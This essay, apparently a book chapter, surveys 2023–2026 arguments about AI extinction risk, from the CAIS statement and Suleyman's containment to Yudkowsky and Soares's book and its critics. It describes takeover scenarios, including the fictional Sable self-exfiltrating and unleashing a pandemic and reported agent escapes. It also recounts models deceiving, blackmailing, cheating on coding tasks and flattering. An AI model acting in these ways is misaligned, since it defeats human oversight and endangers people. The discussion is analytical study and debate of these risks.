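On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. IT Brew (2023) counted more than 350 names and noted that Yann LeCun of Meta, who had won the Turing Award like Hinton and Bengio, did not sign.

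Bostrom had relied on thought experiments and a poll that most of the famous researchers ignored. By 2023, an author could say that the people building AI thought it might kill everyone. Darren McKee did so when defending the dramatic cover of *Uncontrollable*. Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors had used similar evidence in a *New York Times* essay in March 2023. According to Stuff (2023), they cited a survey of 700 AI researchers and said that half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Only 162 people had answered that question, and others who were asked a more general question about extinction gave a median of 5%. A year later, the University of Oxford (2024) listed Harari, a historian, with Hinton and Stuart Russell among the notable co-authors of an expert warning.

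The statement commits its signatories to very little, because it gives no probability, date or mechanism. Someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it in good conscience. The Center's list of dangers ranged from chemical weapons designed with AI to machines that escape human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023). Some signatories may therefore have been thinking of terrorists using AI.

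Critics mostly questioned the signatories' motives. The same article quotes the columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was good marketing for someone like Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It adds that social media companies had once asked for regulation and then helped to write it. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, were wary of people who want to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters". They also argued that the signatories should shut down their data centres at once if they thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, and should put harms that were already happening first if they thought the danger was further off.

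The complaint about motives is reasonable when applied to the executives, but it doesn't fit Hinton, who had left Google to speak freely, or the many professors who signed. Meta also had a commercial interest in not signing. The dilemma leaves out Dafoe and Russell's point that work on a distant danger may need to start early.

A later survey by University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that for most of them it wasn't extinction. That is evidence against treating the signatories as representative of the field. But a researcher who put the risk of extinction at 5% could still worry more about disinformation and not mention extinction in the survey.

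### Suleyman on containment

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was running another AI company when he published *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with the journalist Michael Bhaskar. He expected AI with its own goals to become a legitimate worry in perhaps eight to twelve years. The book is mainly about what people will do with AI and synthetic biology as both become cheap. Suleyman recalls a seminar speaker explaining that a DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes genetic material to order, cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and would fit in a garage.

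A small calculation shows why the number of users matters so much. Suppose that each person able to cause a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of *n* people does it is

$$1-(1-0.000001)^n$$

If the number of such people grows from 1,000 to 100,000, the risk rises from about 0.1% to about 10% a year, or from about 1% to about 63% over a decade. This happens even if nobody becomes more malicious and no machine acts against its instructions.

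Suleyman calls his remedy containment, meaning the ability to limit a technology and, if necessary, shut it down. He argues that inventors rarely have this ability. In an extract reproduced in Rowe's *FROM THE PAGE* (2025), he compares the makers of the atomic bomb, who could not stop a nuclear war, with Henry Ford, who could not stop a car accident. But the methods that would stop misuse could also be frightening. The College of Europe's *The coming wave* describes the dilemma as a choice between unprecedented harm and overbearing surveillance.

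The book ends with ten steps, including more safety research, outside audits, limits on the supply of advanced chips, treaties and popular movements. Reviewers found this the weakest part. A review published by Air University, the US Air Force's university, called most of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable". A review in Issues in Science and Technology pointed out that the first chapter is called "Containment Is Not Possible" and the second-to-last "Containment Must Be Possible". Suleyman has to show that containment is possible, not only that it is needed.

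To make his case, Suleyman would have to show that powerful technologies nearly always spread, that this one will favour attackers once it has spread, and that somebody could stop it without building a police state. His history supports the first claim fairly well, though histories of technology tend to focus on inventions that caught on. He treats nuclear weapons as a partial exception because they are expensive and need rare materials. Training a leading AI model is also expensive and needs scarce chips, but once a company has released the finished model, anyone can copy it for almost nothing. Limits on chips can therefore delay the spread of AI, which is roughly what Suleyman hopes for, but they can't withdraw a model that is already out. The third claim has the least support, and his own evidence that containment has failed before weakens the case that his ten steps would achieve it.

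### Harari's agents

Harari sees danger in handing decisions to machines. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he says the main risk *Nexus* (2024) was meant to explain is that AI can make decisions and create ideas by itself. A printing press, by contrast, could copy the Bible but could not write a new holy book. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about *Nexus*, he says that AI might as well stand for "alien intelligence", a phrase Kevin Kelly had used more cheerfully. Harari imagines millions of AI agents in banks, companies, universities and armies, with no single supercomputer in charge.

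His chief example is Myanmar, where Facebook's software recommended posts that stirred up hatred of the Rohingya minority in 2016 and 2017. Facebook had set the software to keep people on the site, and outrage was good at keeping them there. This is Russell's argument about recommender systems, applied to a real atrocity. But people wrote the posts and soldiers did the killing, so it is hard to say how much difference the recommendations made.

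Harari's most original argument is about governments. He describes a democracy as a network in which many people make decisions and can correct one another through elections, courts and a free press. In a dictatorship, all information flows to the centre. Soviet planners had more of it than they could process, which was one reason their economy failed. AI improves with more data, so it might make central control efficient for the first time. But AI would still make mistakes, and nobody in a dictatorship would be able to correct them.

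Harari thinks dictators should fear AI too. He says that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, but powerful subordinates overthrew, killed or manipulated dozens of them. An AI that advises a paranoid ruler has only one person to manipulate. A machine could gain control of a country this way without robots or a fast takeoff, which is easier to picture than Bostrom's version. However, Roman generals wanted power, and Harari needs a separate reason to think an AI would. He takes one from Bostrom, along with the paperclip example.

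He also overstates the contrast between a tool and an agent. A bank that lets software refuse loans has chosen to do so, and could stop. His argument is stronger where software makes so many decisions, so quickly, that nobody reviews them.

### Two books on losing control

McKee's *Uncontrollable* (2023) and Roman Yampolskiy's *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) stay closer to the older argument. McKee first predicts superintelligence in ten years, then says ten or perhaps thirty, according to a mostly admiring review by Bayesian Investor, also titled *Uncontrollable* (2025). He sets a lower bar for superintelligence than Bostrom did, at one point counting any system that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human expert.

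McKee's main illustration is Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human or to allow harm through inaction. McKee asks whether a robot bound by this law could perform surgery, which starts by injuring the patient. The reviewer replies that existing AI systems have enough common sense to answer this question. A few years earlier, the reviewer had worried that engineers would have to program such laws into machines too simple to understand them. Chatbots made this worry look dated, but they didn't show that a system that understands a rule will follow it.

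The reviewer also says McKee doesn't quite explain why a badly aligned machine would kill everyone. A machine devoted to preventing harm might instead spend most of the world's wealth on curing disease and leave people safe but bored. McKee proposes a "moonshot" programme to develop safe AI within the decade, supported by public research money and stricter liability for companies. The reviewer objects that the original moonshot could hire rocket scientists with a record of success, whereas alignment researchers don't agree on which of their methods work.

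Yampolskiy, who had catalogued the sceptics' objections in 2021, tries to show that nobody can fully control a superintelligence. He gives the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that takes the order literally stops in the middle of the motorway, while a more sensible one waits for a safe place. A car that guesses at the passenger's motives drives to the nearest toilet, and one that decides for itself what is best for the passenger may drive to the gym. The passenger's order matters less as the car gets better at serving the passenger's interests.

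He also argues that no machine can be perfectly obedient, because a machine ordered to disobey can't comply: obeying the order would break it. This is true, but no human employee could follow that order either, and employers manage well enough without perfect obedience. Another argument is that people can't predict what a smarter system will do. A beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves either, but can safely predict who will win. So unpredictable moves are dangerous only if the machine's goals are bad, which the argument was supposed to establish.

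Yampolskiy's attempt to prove that control is impossible has a similar weakness to Landgrebe and Smith's earlier attempt to prove that human-level AI is impossible. His argument shows that an ideal is out of reach, when something short of the ideal might be enough. He argues more persuasively that developers should have the burden of proving they can control a superintelligence before they build one, and that until then they should stick to narrow tools.

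### AI that can't predict

In *AI Snake Oil*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) think the term "AI" causes confusion because it covers very different technologies. They compare it to a language whose only word for cars, bicycles and spacecraft is "vehicle", so that people argue about whether vehicles harm the environment without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces text or images, and they consider it a real advance that companies oversell and release carelessly. Institutions use predictive AI to guess what will happen to a person and decide how to treat them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it often doesn't work at all.

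In one of their cases, software estimated that an 85-year-old patient would be ready to leave care after 17 days. Her insurer stopped paying then, although she was in severe pain and couldn't push a walker without help. Other companies claim to judge job applicants from a 30-second video. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, Narayanan described how a journalist digitally added a bookshelf behind an applicant and got a very different score.

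Their evidence on crime is more systematic. Researchers often score tools that predict reoffending by pairing a person who reoffended with one who did not, and checking how often the tool gives the first a higher risk. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and Narayanan says the best tools are right less than 70% of the time. The book also describes a contest in which 457 researchers tried to predict how children's lives would turn out, using thousands of facts about each family. The best entries did only slightly better than a simple formula that used four facts. More data might not help much, because nobody records things like a defendant's remorse or plans.

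Narayanan describes the crime prediction tools as "only slightly more accurate than the flip of a coin", which undersells a tool that is close to 70% accurate. In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, Inzlicht points out that the fair comparison is with the people who would otherwise decide, and argues that human judgement is inconsistent, biased and usually worse. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is about accountability, since a defendant can at least ask a judge for reasons.

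Many of the systems Harari calls alien agents, the ones that decide on loans and jobs, are what Narayanan and Kapoor call predictive AI. Harari fears these systems' intelligence, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt they have much. Both can be right that the systems are dangerous, because an institution can give a great deal of power to software that works badly.

| Book | Main example | Who or what is to blame | Remedy |
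|---|---|---|---|
| *The Coming Wave* | A DNA synthesiser in a garage | Competition that no company or country can afford to leave | Ten steps toward containment |
| *Nexus* | Facebook's recommendations in Myanmar | Software that makes decisions, and the people who let it | Institutions that catch and correct mistakes |
| *Uncontrollable* | Asimov's laws | Haste, when nobody knows how to align AI | A moonshot for safe AI |
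| *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* | A car that takes orders | Developers who assume they can keep control | Narrow tools only |
| *AI Snake Oil* | Software that predicts crime | Companies that sell it and officials who buy it | Reject what can't work, and defend against specific threats |

### The ladder of generality

*AI Snake Oil* also devotes a chapter to whether advanced AI could end humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a ladder on which each rung is a more flexible way of computing, and they reject the idea of a line between ordinary AI and AGI. The bottom rung is machines built for a single job. Above it are programmable computers, stored-program computers, machine learning, deep learning, models trained in advance on huge amounts of data, and models that follow instructions in plain language. ChatGPT is on this last rung, the highest so far. They say they don't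 know what the next rung is or how many remain.

Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* sympathetically sets out several of their conclusions. Programmers have used software to make better software for decades, so AI that helps to improve AI is nothing new. Much human knowledge isn't written down, and a machine would have to gain it slowly, through experience. Self-driving cars, for example, looked nearly ready in the late 2010s but needed years more on real streets to learn about unusual situations. And if an AI did attack people, they would have AI of their own to help them.

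The ladder is a good corrective to the "brain in a box", but a history of gradual steps isn't enough to show that a sudden jump won't happen. The book's claim that "we're not very high up on the ladder yet" is hard to know without knowing how tall the ladder is. The recent rungs also came quickly. Deep learning took off in 2012, large pretrained language models in about 2018 and ChatGPT in 2022. Three dates are too few to establish a trend, but they show no sign of slowing.

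Steady automation can also produce a sudden acceleration. If machines do 90% of the work of AI research instantly and people do the other 10% at the old speed, research can go at most ten times as fast. At 99% the limit is a hundred times, and at 100% people no longer limit the speed, so most of the speedup comes from automating the last few percent. To rule out a jump, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that something else, such as computing power or slow experiments, holds research back at that point.

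Their best candidate is experience of the real world. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, published in *Asterisk*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two reasons for delay: developers have to wait for a system to fail in real conditions, and people may not want it tested on them. This is plausible for cars and medicines, but less so for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many of the answers. Programming is a large part of AI research.

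A graded view of AI is not necessarily reassuring, either. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, also replace a single threshold with levels of performance, generality and autonomy, partly so that people can assess the risks at each level. Their co-authors include Dafoe and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Narayanan and Kapoor kept their view, which later became part of "AI as Normal Technology".

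The treacherous turn could undermine their claim about defence, because AI that people rely on for protection might not be trustworthy either. But their practical advice doesn't depend on the ladder. A virus could escape from a laboratory with or without AI, so they want tighter laboratory security and controls on the components needed to engineer one. Suleyman, who draws on the biologist Kevin Esvelt's plans to delay, detect and defend against engineered pandemics, could agree with most of that.

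## 2025: "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Until about 2022, MIRI worked mainly on technical research that might have made superintelligence safe to build. It then turned to raising the alarm, as MIRI (2025) told its donors, and in 2025 that effort centred on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom had hedged his conclusion, and Ord had put the risk from AI at 1 in 10. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) write that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and add that they aren't exaggerating for effect. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky thought the tone might put some people off, but that somebody had to say it.

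The claim is conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares think people can still prevent the disaster by not building the machine.

### From training to extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares expect somebody to build superintelligence eventually unless governments intervene. Kraus lists their reasons: some AI companies openly plan to build it and could make a lot of money from it, AI could take over much of the research, and no law of physics prevents silicon from matching the brain. They mostly avoid predicting when it will happen.

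Yudkowsky and Soares next argue that modern AI is "grown, not crafted", so its engineers can't tell how it will behave by inspecting it. They compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but can't tell from its DNA how the child will behave.

Training also produces something like wanting. The chess program Stockfish defends its pieces, lays traps and usually wins. Yudkowsky and Soares say it "wants" to win, meaning only that it steers towards winning, whether or not it feels anything. Any training that rewards success tends to reward this kind of steering. Companies are also trying to build agents that pursue goals with less supervision, because such agents could be more useful and profitable.

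But the AI may not want what its makers intended. Here Yudkowsky and Soares rely on MIRI's older analogy with natural selection, which gave people a taste for sugar and fat when food was scarce. Give the same people a supermarket and they buy ice cream. The authors describe three places where an AI's goals can go astray in a similar way:

- training may reward something other than what the developers had in mind
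- the preferences that form inside the AI may differ from what training rewarded
- the AI may satisfy those preferences in new ways once it has more power, as people did when they invented ice cream

They conclude that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely" to match human ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's strange preferences would be fatal because a world full of flourishing people is a very particular arrangement, and an AI that wanted something else would have no reason to produce it. Similarly, people have nothing against prime numbers, but they don't care whether their houses contain a prime number of stones, so they don't make sure of it. As well as the old objections about usefulness and trade, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objections that an AI might keep humans as pets, want some altered version of them, or not care enough to kill them.

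*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that humanity would lose a fight against a superintelligence, much as a cavalry regiment from 1825 would lose to a modern army with weapons it had never imagined. A superintelligence would also have the advantages in speed and copying that Bostrom described.

Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity gets only one try. Engineers can test their methods only while the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop them from changing its goals, but the methods have to work once the AI is strong enough to succeed if it tried. They compare the job with three others where mistakes have severe consequences. A fault in a space probe often shows up only after launch, a nuclear reaction can accelerate faster than its operators can respond, and computer security has to hold against an intelligent opponent, which in this case could be the AI.

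*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a stop to all work that could lead to superintelligence. Yudkowsky had already called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. The book also proposes a treaty and would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. By Collier's account, leading companies were using tens of thousands of chips to train a model, so the limit is more than a thousand times lower.

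### Sydney, o1 and Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares use real systems mainly as illustrations. They cite Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as an example of AI growing into alien shapes. In 2023 it tried to break up Kevin Roose's marriage and responded with jealous rage when it failed. Collier replies that a jealous ex-girlfriend isn't alien at all. She doesn't address the more important half of Yudkowsky and Soares's point, which is that Microsoft didn't choose the behaviour. But she also notes that developers have since made open hostility very rare, and that the book leaves this out.

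Another example is OpenAI's o1 model, which testers asked to break into computer systems as a security exercise. One target failed to start because of a fault in the testers' set-up, and o1 found a way around it that they hadn't planned. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies Review Part 2*, cipher objects that the testers had told the model to hack. That is a good objection if the example is supposed to show a model rebelling, but it matters less if the example is supposed to show a model working around obstacles, since nobody had suggested the route o1 took.

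The book's longest illustration is a three-chapter fictional story about an AI called Sable, which by the end of its training can solve the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics at the time. Sable steals a copy of itself, runs it where nobody is watching, gains access to laboratories and starts a pandemic. Later it improves itself into a true superintelligence and covers the Earth with power plants. Huntington (2026), reviewing the book in a family medicine journal, also remarks on how much it relies on stories and fables.

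The story is useful because many readers won't believe that an AI could win until somebody tells them how. Tegmark's 2017 story about the Omega Team was similar, but in that one people stayed in charge, while here the machine acts alone. A story can show that a takeover is imaginable but not that it is likely. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares later compared his position to predicting a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, where he would be sure who wins but not which piece gives checkmate.

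Kraus thinks the story somewhat weakens the book's case, because people could have stopped Sable at each obstacle it gets past. The company could have guarded its model better, or taken it as a warning when Sable began thinking in a language that nobody could interpret. Cheap AI monitors could have read its messages. Instead, the company does no serious safety testing, and a plague lasts for years without anybody suspecting an AI. Kraus adds that there may be billions of other capable AI agents by then, some of them on humanity's side. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to align those agents either, so the AIs might side with each other. Kraus answers that even imperfect alignment might prevent a conspiracy on that scale.

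### How hard is alignment?

Kraus says the book leaves three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win a conflict with humans, and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI. The first is probably the most important, since an AI with decent goals wouldn't start such a conflict.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) think Yudkowsky and Soares have almost no evidence that it is hard to give AI the right goals. The three are not neutral, because they founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, but their complaint is specific. In the chapter on why AI will have the wrong goals, they found a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, and practically no research on real models.

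The book's online supplement lists more examples: models that, in tests, resorted to blackmail or chose to let a person die; a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks; the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler"; ChatGPT's flattery after an update; and chatbots that drove users into delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory of "alien drives" predicts this. Barnett and his co-authors reply that every item looks human, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. This is a fair objection to the word "alien", but it isn't very comforting because, as one reader of their essay pointed out, a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too.

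The dispute about friendly behaviour is more serious. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The comparison is a bit unfair, since nobody trained the colleague to appear generous. But Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour as evidence for their theory, so they have to count good behaviour as at least slight evidence against it.

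Suppose Yudkowsky and Soares's theory implies that a model will misbehave in 10% of tests, and the theory that AI is easy to make nice implies 2%. One bad result then multiplies the odds in favour of their theory over the other by five. A good result has a 90% chance on their theory and a 98% chance on the other, so it lowers those odds by about 8%, and about nineteen good results cancel one bad one. They could avoid counting good results against their theory by arguing that tests on weak systems are no evidence of what a strong one will do, but then they couldn't use the list of bad behaviour as evidence either.

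Barnett and his co-authors also criticize the comparison between AI training and evolution. Natural selection can change only the genes, which hold far less information than a brain and none of what a person learns in a lifetime. Training adjusts every number in the network directly, so they think it is more like raising a child. They argue that a child who grows up where everybody considers lending at interest immoral will almost certainly come to agree. Kraus adds that no engineer watched over evolution, ready to pause it and try something else.

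This weakens the analogy considerably, but the problem it was meant to explain remains, because two sets of goals that lead to the same behaviour in training get the same reward, no matter how finely engineers can adjust the network. Barnett and his co-authors accept that "reward hacking", or specification gaming, is a real and continuing problem, so they agree that developers don't always get what they intended.

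Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism is that AI could help solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to find a solution would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good solutions from bad ones. They accept that AI could help researchers see what is happening inside a model, but say that researchers might see a problem and still be unable to fix it. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system that is clever enough to be useful and still safe enough to use. Nobody had settled this question in 2025, and the book can't justify the certainty of its title without settling it.

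### Is it the argument of 2008?

Collier traces the core of the book's argument to Yudkowsky's writing from 2005 to 2008. Yudkowsky then had a low opinion of neural networks, which he has since admitted was a mistake. He also predicted that AI would go from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's in almost no time, but Collier points out that it has spent a long time between the two. In Collier's view, Yudkowsky and Soares have added new examples to an argument about hand-written programs.

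Collier's main example is the switch from hand-written to grown AI, which left the prediction of alien values unchanged. She argues that if Yudkowsky still believes an AI's values warp when it rewrites itself, it hardly matters how engineers made the earlier, weaker version, and the chapter about growing AI is unnecessary. She adds that growing AI might even help, because the models learn human values and ways of thinking from human writing.

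The old and new arguments are compatible, though. A hand-written AI might begin with the right goals and lose them while learning to think better. A grown AI could also change its goals, and it might never have the right ones in the first place. If so, deep learning added a second way to fail and made the outlook worse, because in 2008 a sufficiently careful design might have been enough. The new premise would then add something to the argument, but Collier's point about human writing still needs an answer.

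The dispute over fast takeoff is harder to resolve. Yudkowsky had defended the idea at length in a debate with Robin Hanson, later published as a book, but he told Collier that the 2025 argument doesn't depend on it. Yet *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement for MIRI that he and Soares co-wrote, says that human-level AI will probably lead "quickly" to superintelligence. Its example is Go, where programs went in about a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

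Someone can expect a fast takeoff without relying on it in their argument, and the Sable story gives Yudkowsky some support here. Sable considers making itself much smarter but decides to wait, because it hasn't solved its own alignment problem and a smarter successor might have different goals. Much of the takeover therefore happens before any intelligence explosion.

Collier makes much the same objection as Adamczewski did in 2019, that gradual progress would give engineers more than one try. Kraus independently found that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain why there would be a clean break between AI that is safe to study and AI that could win. Barnett and his co-authors use Microsoft as an example of something in between, too powerful for anyone simply to switch off but nowhere near able to take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar stage, in which people can notice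 and correct problems.

In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a story about people who raise dragons as slaves. Whether the dragons grow quickly or slowly, one day they will be big enough to roast their owners together. Similarly, even if an AI's abilities grow smoothly, there is a first moment when it could win, and an AI that has been waiting for that moment might suddenly change its behaviour. This answer is coherent, but it relies on Bostrom's treacherous turn, which requires the AI to already have bad goals and to have hidden them well through every earlier stage.

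| | If AI suddenly leaps past people | If AI improves steadily, even if fast |
|---|---|---|
| Only one try | Follows directly, because nobody could practise on anything similar | Follows if AI hides bad goals until it can win |
| Research on current models | Is of little use | Is useful, especially if it can detect hidden goals |
| Who opposes the AI | Humanity, alone | Humanity and other AI systems, unless those collude |
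| Near-certain extinction | Is easier to defend | Also requires people to miss or ignore years of warnings |
| A limit of eight chips | Makes sense, since a small project could leap ahead | Is harder to justify if looser limits would leave time to react |

Yudkowsky is right that AI would still pose some danger without a fast takeoff, but Collier is right that the certainty of disaster mostly depends on one. Collier still thinks increasingly capable AI systems have a real chance of taking over the world.

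Recent evidence points to fast but gradual progress, which *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes from a sudden jump. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) draws on a November 2026 report by the evaluation group METR on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Jurkovic cites a comparison that puts the real world about four months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario, which reached the same speed-up in March 2027. Collier had described that scenario as relatively extreme. Engineers may therefore have much less time to learn from weaker systems than Collier hoped, though this evidence doesn't show that a sudden jump is coming.

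### How much depends on "probably"

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz liked the book and agrees with it, except that he would add "probably" before "dies", according to *Book Review*. Scott Alexander, another prominent blogger, also recommended it, though he is less certain than its authors. In his endorsement, Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction but praises the proposals for global guardrails. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

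"Probably" is a bigger change than it sounds. The argument depends on at least five things being true of a superintelligence: it has goals of its own, they are the wrong goals, they leave no place for people, it defeats people who resist it, and nobody corrects it in time. If each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance of extinction is about 59%. At 99% each, it is about 95%. Kraus mentions that Yudkowsky once told Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. Even if somebody were certain to build a superintelligence, each of the five would have to be about 99.9% likely to produce that figure.

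The policy depends on these numbers. Collier says that mainstream safety organisations think the chip limits are impossible to carry out, and would wreck the world economy if they were carried out. Yudkowsky and Soares also want countries to enforce a ban by military force, and The Spectator's *The end is nigh* objects that this could easily start a nuclear war. Soares told an interviewer that he could imagine supporting air strikes on data centres in Canada if the centres had a real chance of producing superintelligence, and likened this to American strikes on Iran's uranium enrichment sites.

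A dangerous ban is better than certain extinction. But if the risk of extinction is 10%, the ban could be the greater danger, depending on how likely it is to cause a war and how many people would survive one. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* holds that the only question that matters about the book is whether its claim is correct, but the case for the treaty also depends on how large the risk is if extinction isn't certain.

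### The authors one year later

On the first anniversary of the book's publication, Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Sabien (2026) posted a review of the year, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, subtitled "One Year Closer". They recount how AI agents learned to do hours of programming, how Anthropic's Mythos model acquired the hacking ability of a nation-state, and how agents escaped from OpenAI's control that summer and attacked other companies. They also offered readers 1,000 free e-books "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

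These events count in favour of the book's less extreme claims. Barnett and his co-authors had complained of missing evidence, and these systems did things on a large scale that their makers hadn't intended. Sable's escape also looks less far-fetched than it did in 2025. But in the story nobody suspects an AI, whereas in 2026 people found out within months. Yudkowsky and colleagues stress how long that took. The agents began breaking loose in May, OpenAI partly admitted it at the end of July, and the public learned in August that it was worse. Soares said the attack on one of the companies, Hugging Face, gave him hope because it showed people part of his argument without, as far as anyone knew, doing lasting harm.

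Soares has since changed some details but kept the thesis. *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026) calls everyone's death "the most likely outcome" of building smarter-than-human AI with anything like current methods, which is milder than the book's "will die". It also says that a "slightly weaker" view, that rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10% risk of extinction, has become mainstream among AI researchers. The difference is more than slight, since someone who puts the risk at 10% expects humanity to survive.

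Soares has moved further from his critics on the speed of a takeover. Gioino reports that in October 2026 he said a real escaped AI would probably act faster than Sable, and spoke of "an intelligence explosion". Soares, who hasn't paid into his pension for about a decade, also gave a date, which the book had mostly avoided. He put the chance that humanity has less than ten years left at more than half, a figure that already allows for the possibility that people stop in time.

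## 2025 and 2026: critics of the industry, normal-technology authors and new warnings

In the spring of 2025, a few months before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, three books and a long essay published over about five weeks told readers not to worry about superintelligence. ChatGPT had weakened the older reassurance that there are things machines can't do, so most of the new authors asked who gains from the fear and who owns the machines, or argued that even a very clever machine wouldn't have much power.

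### Hype, empire and ideology

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, stay closest to the older position. In *The AI Con* they argue that "AI" is a marketing term for several unrelated kinds of automation, and that a chatbot strings likely words together while its users supply the meaning. They see predictions of doom as hype, since boosters and doomers both tell investors that the product will soon be immensely powerful. They advise readers to ask what a system automates and who benefits, and to ridicule the claims that deserve it.

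That is sound advice for a school or hospital deciding whether to buy software. It is a weaker answer to the extinction argument, because renaming a machine doesn't change what it can do. An AI agent that breaks into a company's computers does the same damage even if people describe it as only producing text.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) applies the same suspicion to the idea of AI that repeatedly improves itself. Anthropic commissioned METR's November 2026 report on how much AI was speeding up its research, and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. These are good reasons to be wary of METR's estimate, but they don't show it is too high.

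Hao's *Empire of AI* is about power. She describes workers in Kenya who, for a few dollars an hour, read descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could filter them out of its models. Inside the company she found two factions, "boomers" who expected AI to save the world and "doomers" who feared it would end the world. Both thought that human-level AI was coming and that the right people had to build it first. O'Sullivan (2025) makes a related complaint in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, that technology's "prophets" present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Hao's alternative is small and local, like the speech recognition that a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand built for its own language, using recordings that speakers had agreed to share.

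Little of this contradicts the warnings about extinction. An unaccountable company would also be a bad one to put in charge of a machine it couldn't control. Hao's reporting reassures readers about extinction only if they assume the companies will keep control of what they build.

Adam Becker, a journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, attacks the ideas themselves in *More Everything Forever*. He argues that fear of an AI apocalypse and hope of an AI paradise come from the same ideology, which treats every problem as technical and promises an escape from all limits, including death. Vallor, who recommended the book in *Nautilus*, was struck by Becker's account of his childhood faith, encouraged by *Star Trek*, that technology would deliver the future.

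Becker makes a good case against assuming that growth curves continue forever. If energy use grew by 3% a year, people would need the Sun's entire output in about a thousand years, so the growth has to stop. But progress in AI could stop far above human level. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and nothing suggests that it is the best thinking machine physics allows. Becker's history of the ideology explains why some rich people found the extinction story attractive, but an argument with embarrassing origins can still be right, so readers still have to check its premises.

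### Ability is not power

Narayanan and Kapoor made the most important change to the argument. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without needing drastic laws or technical breakthroughs to do so. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word doesn't mean minor. They expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades.

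Their reason is that an invention has to pass through several stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people decide whether to use them and reorganise their work. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight to test on patients. An AI that designs it overnight cuts the total from ten years to about eight, and an AI ten times cleverer would save almost no more time.

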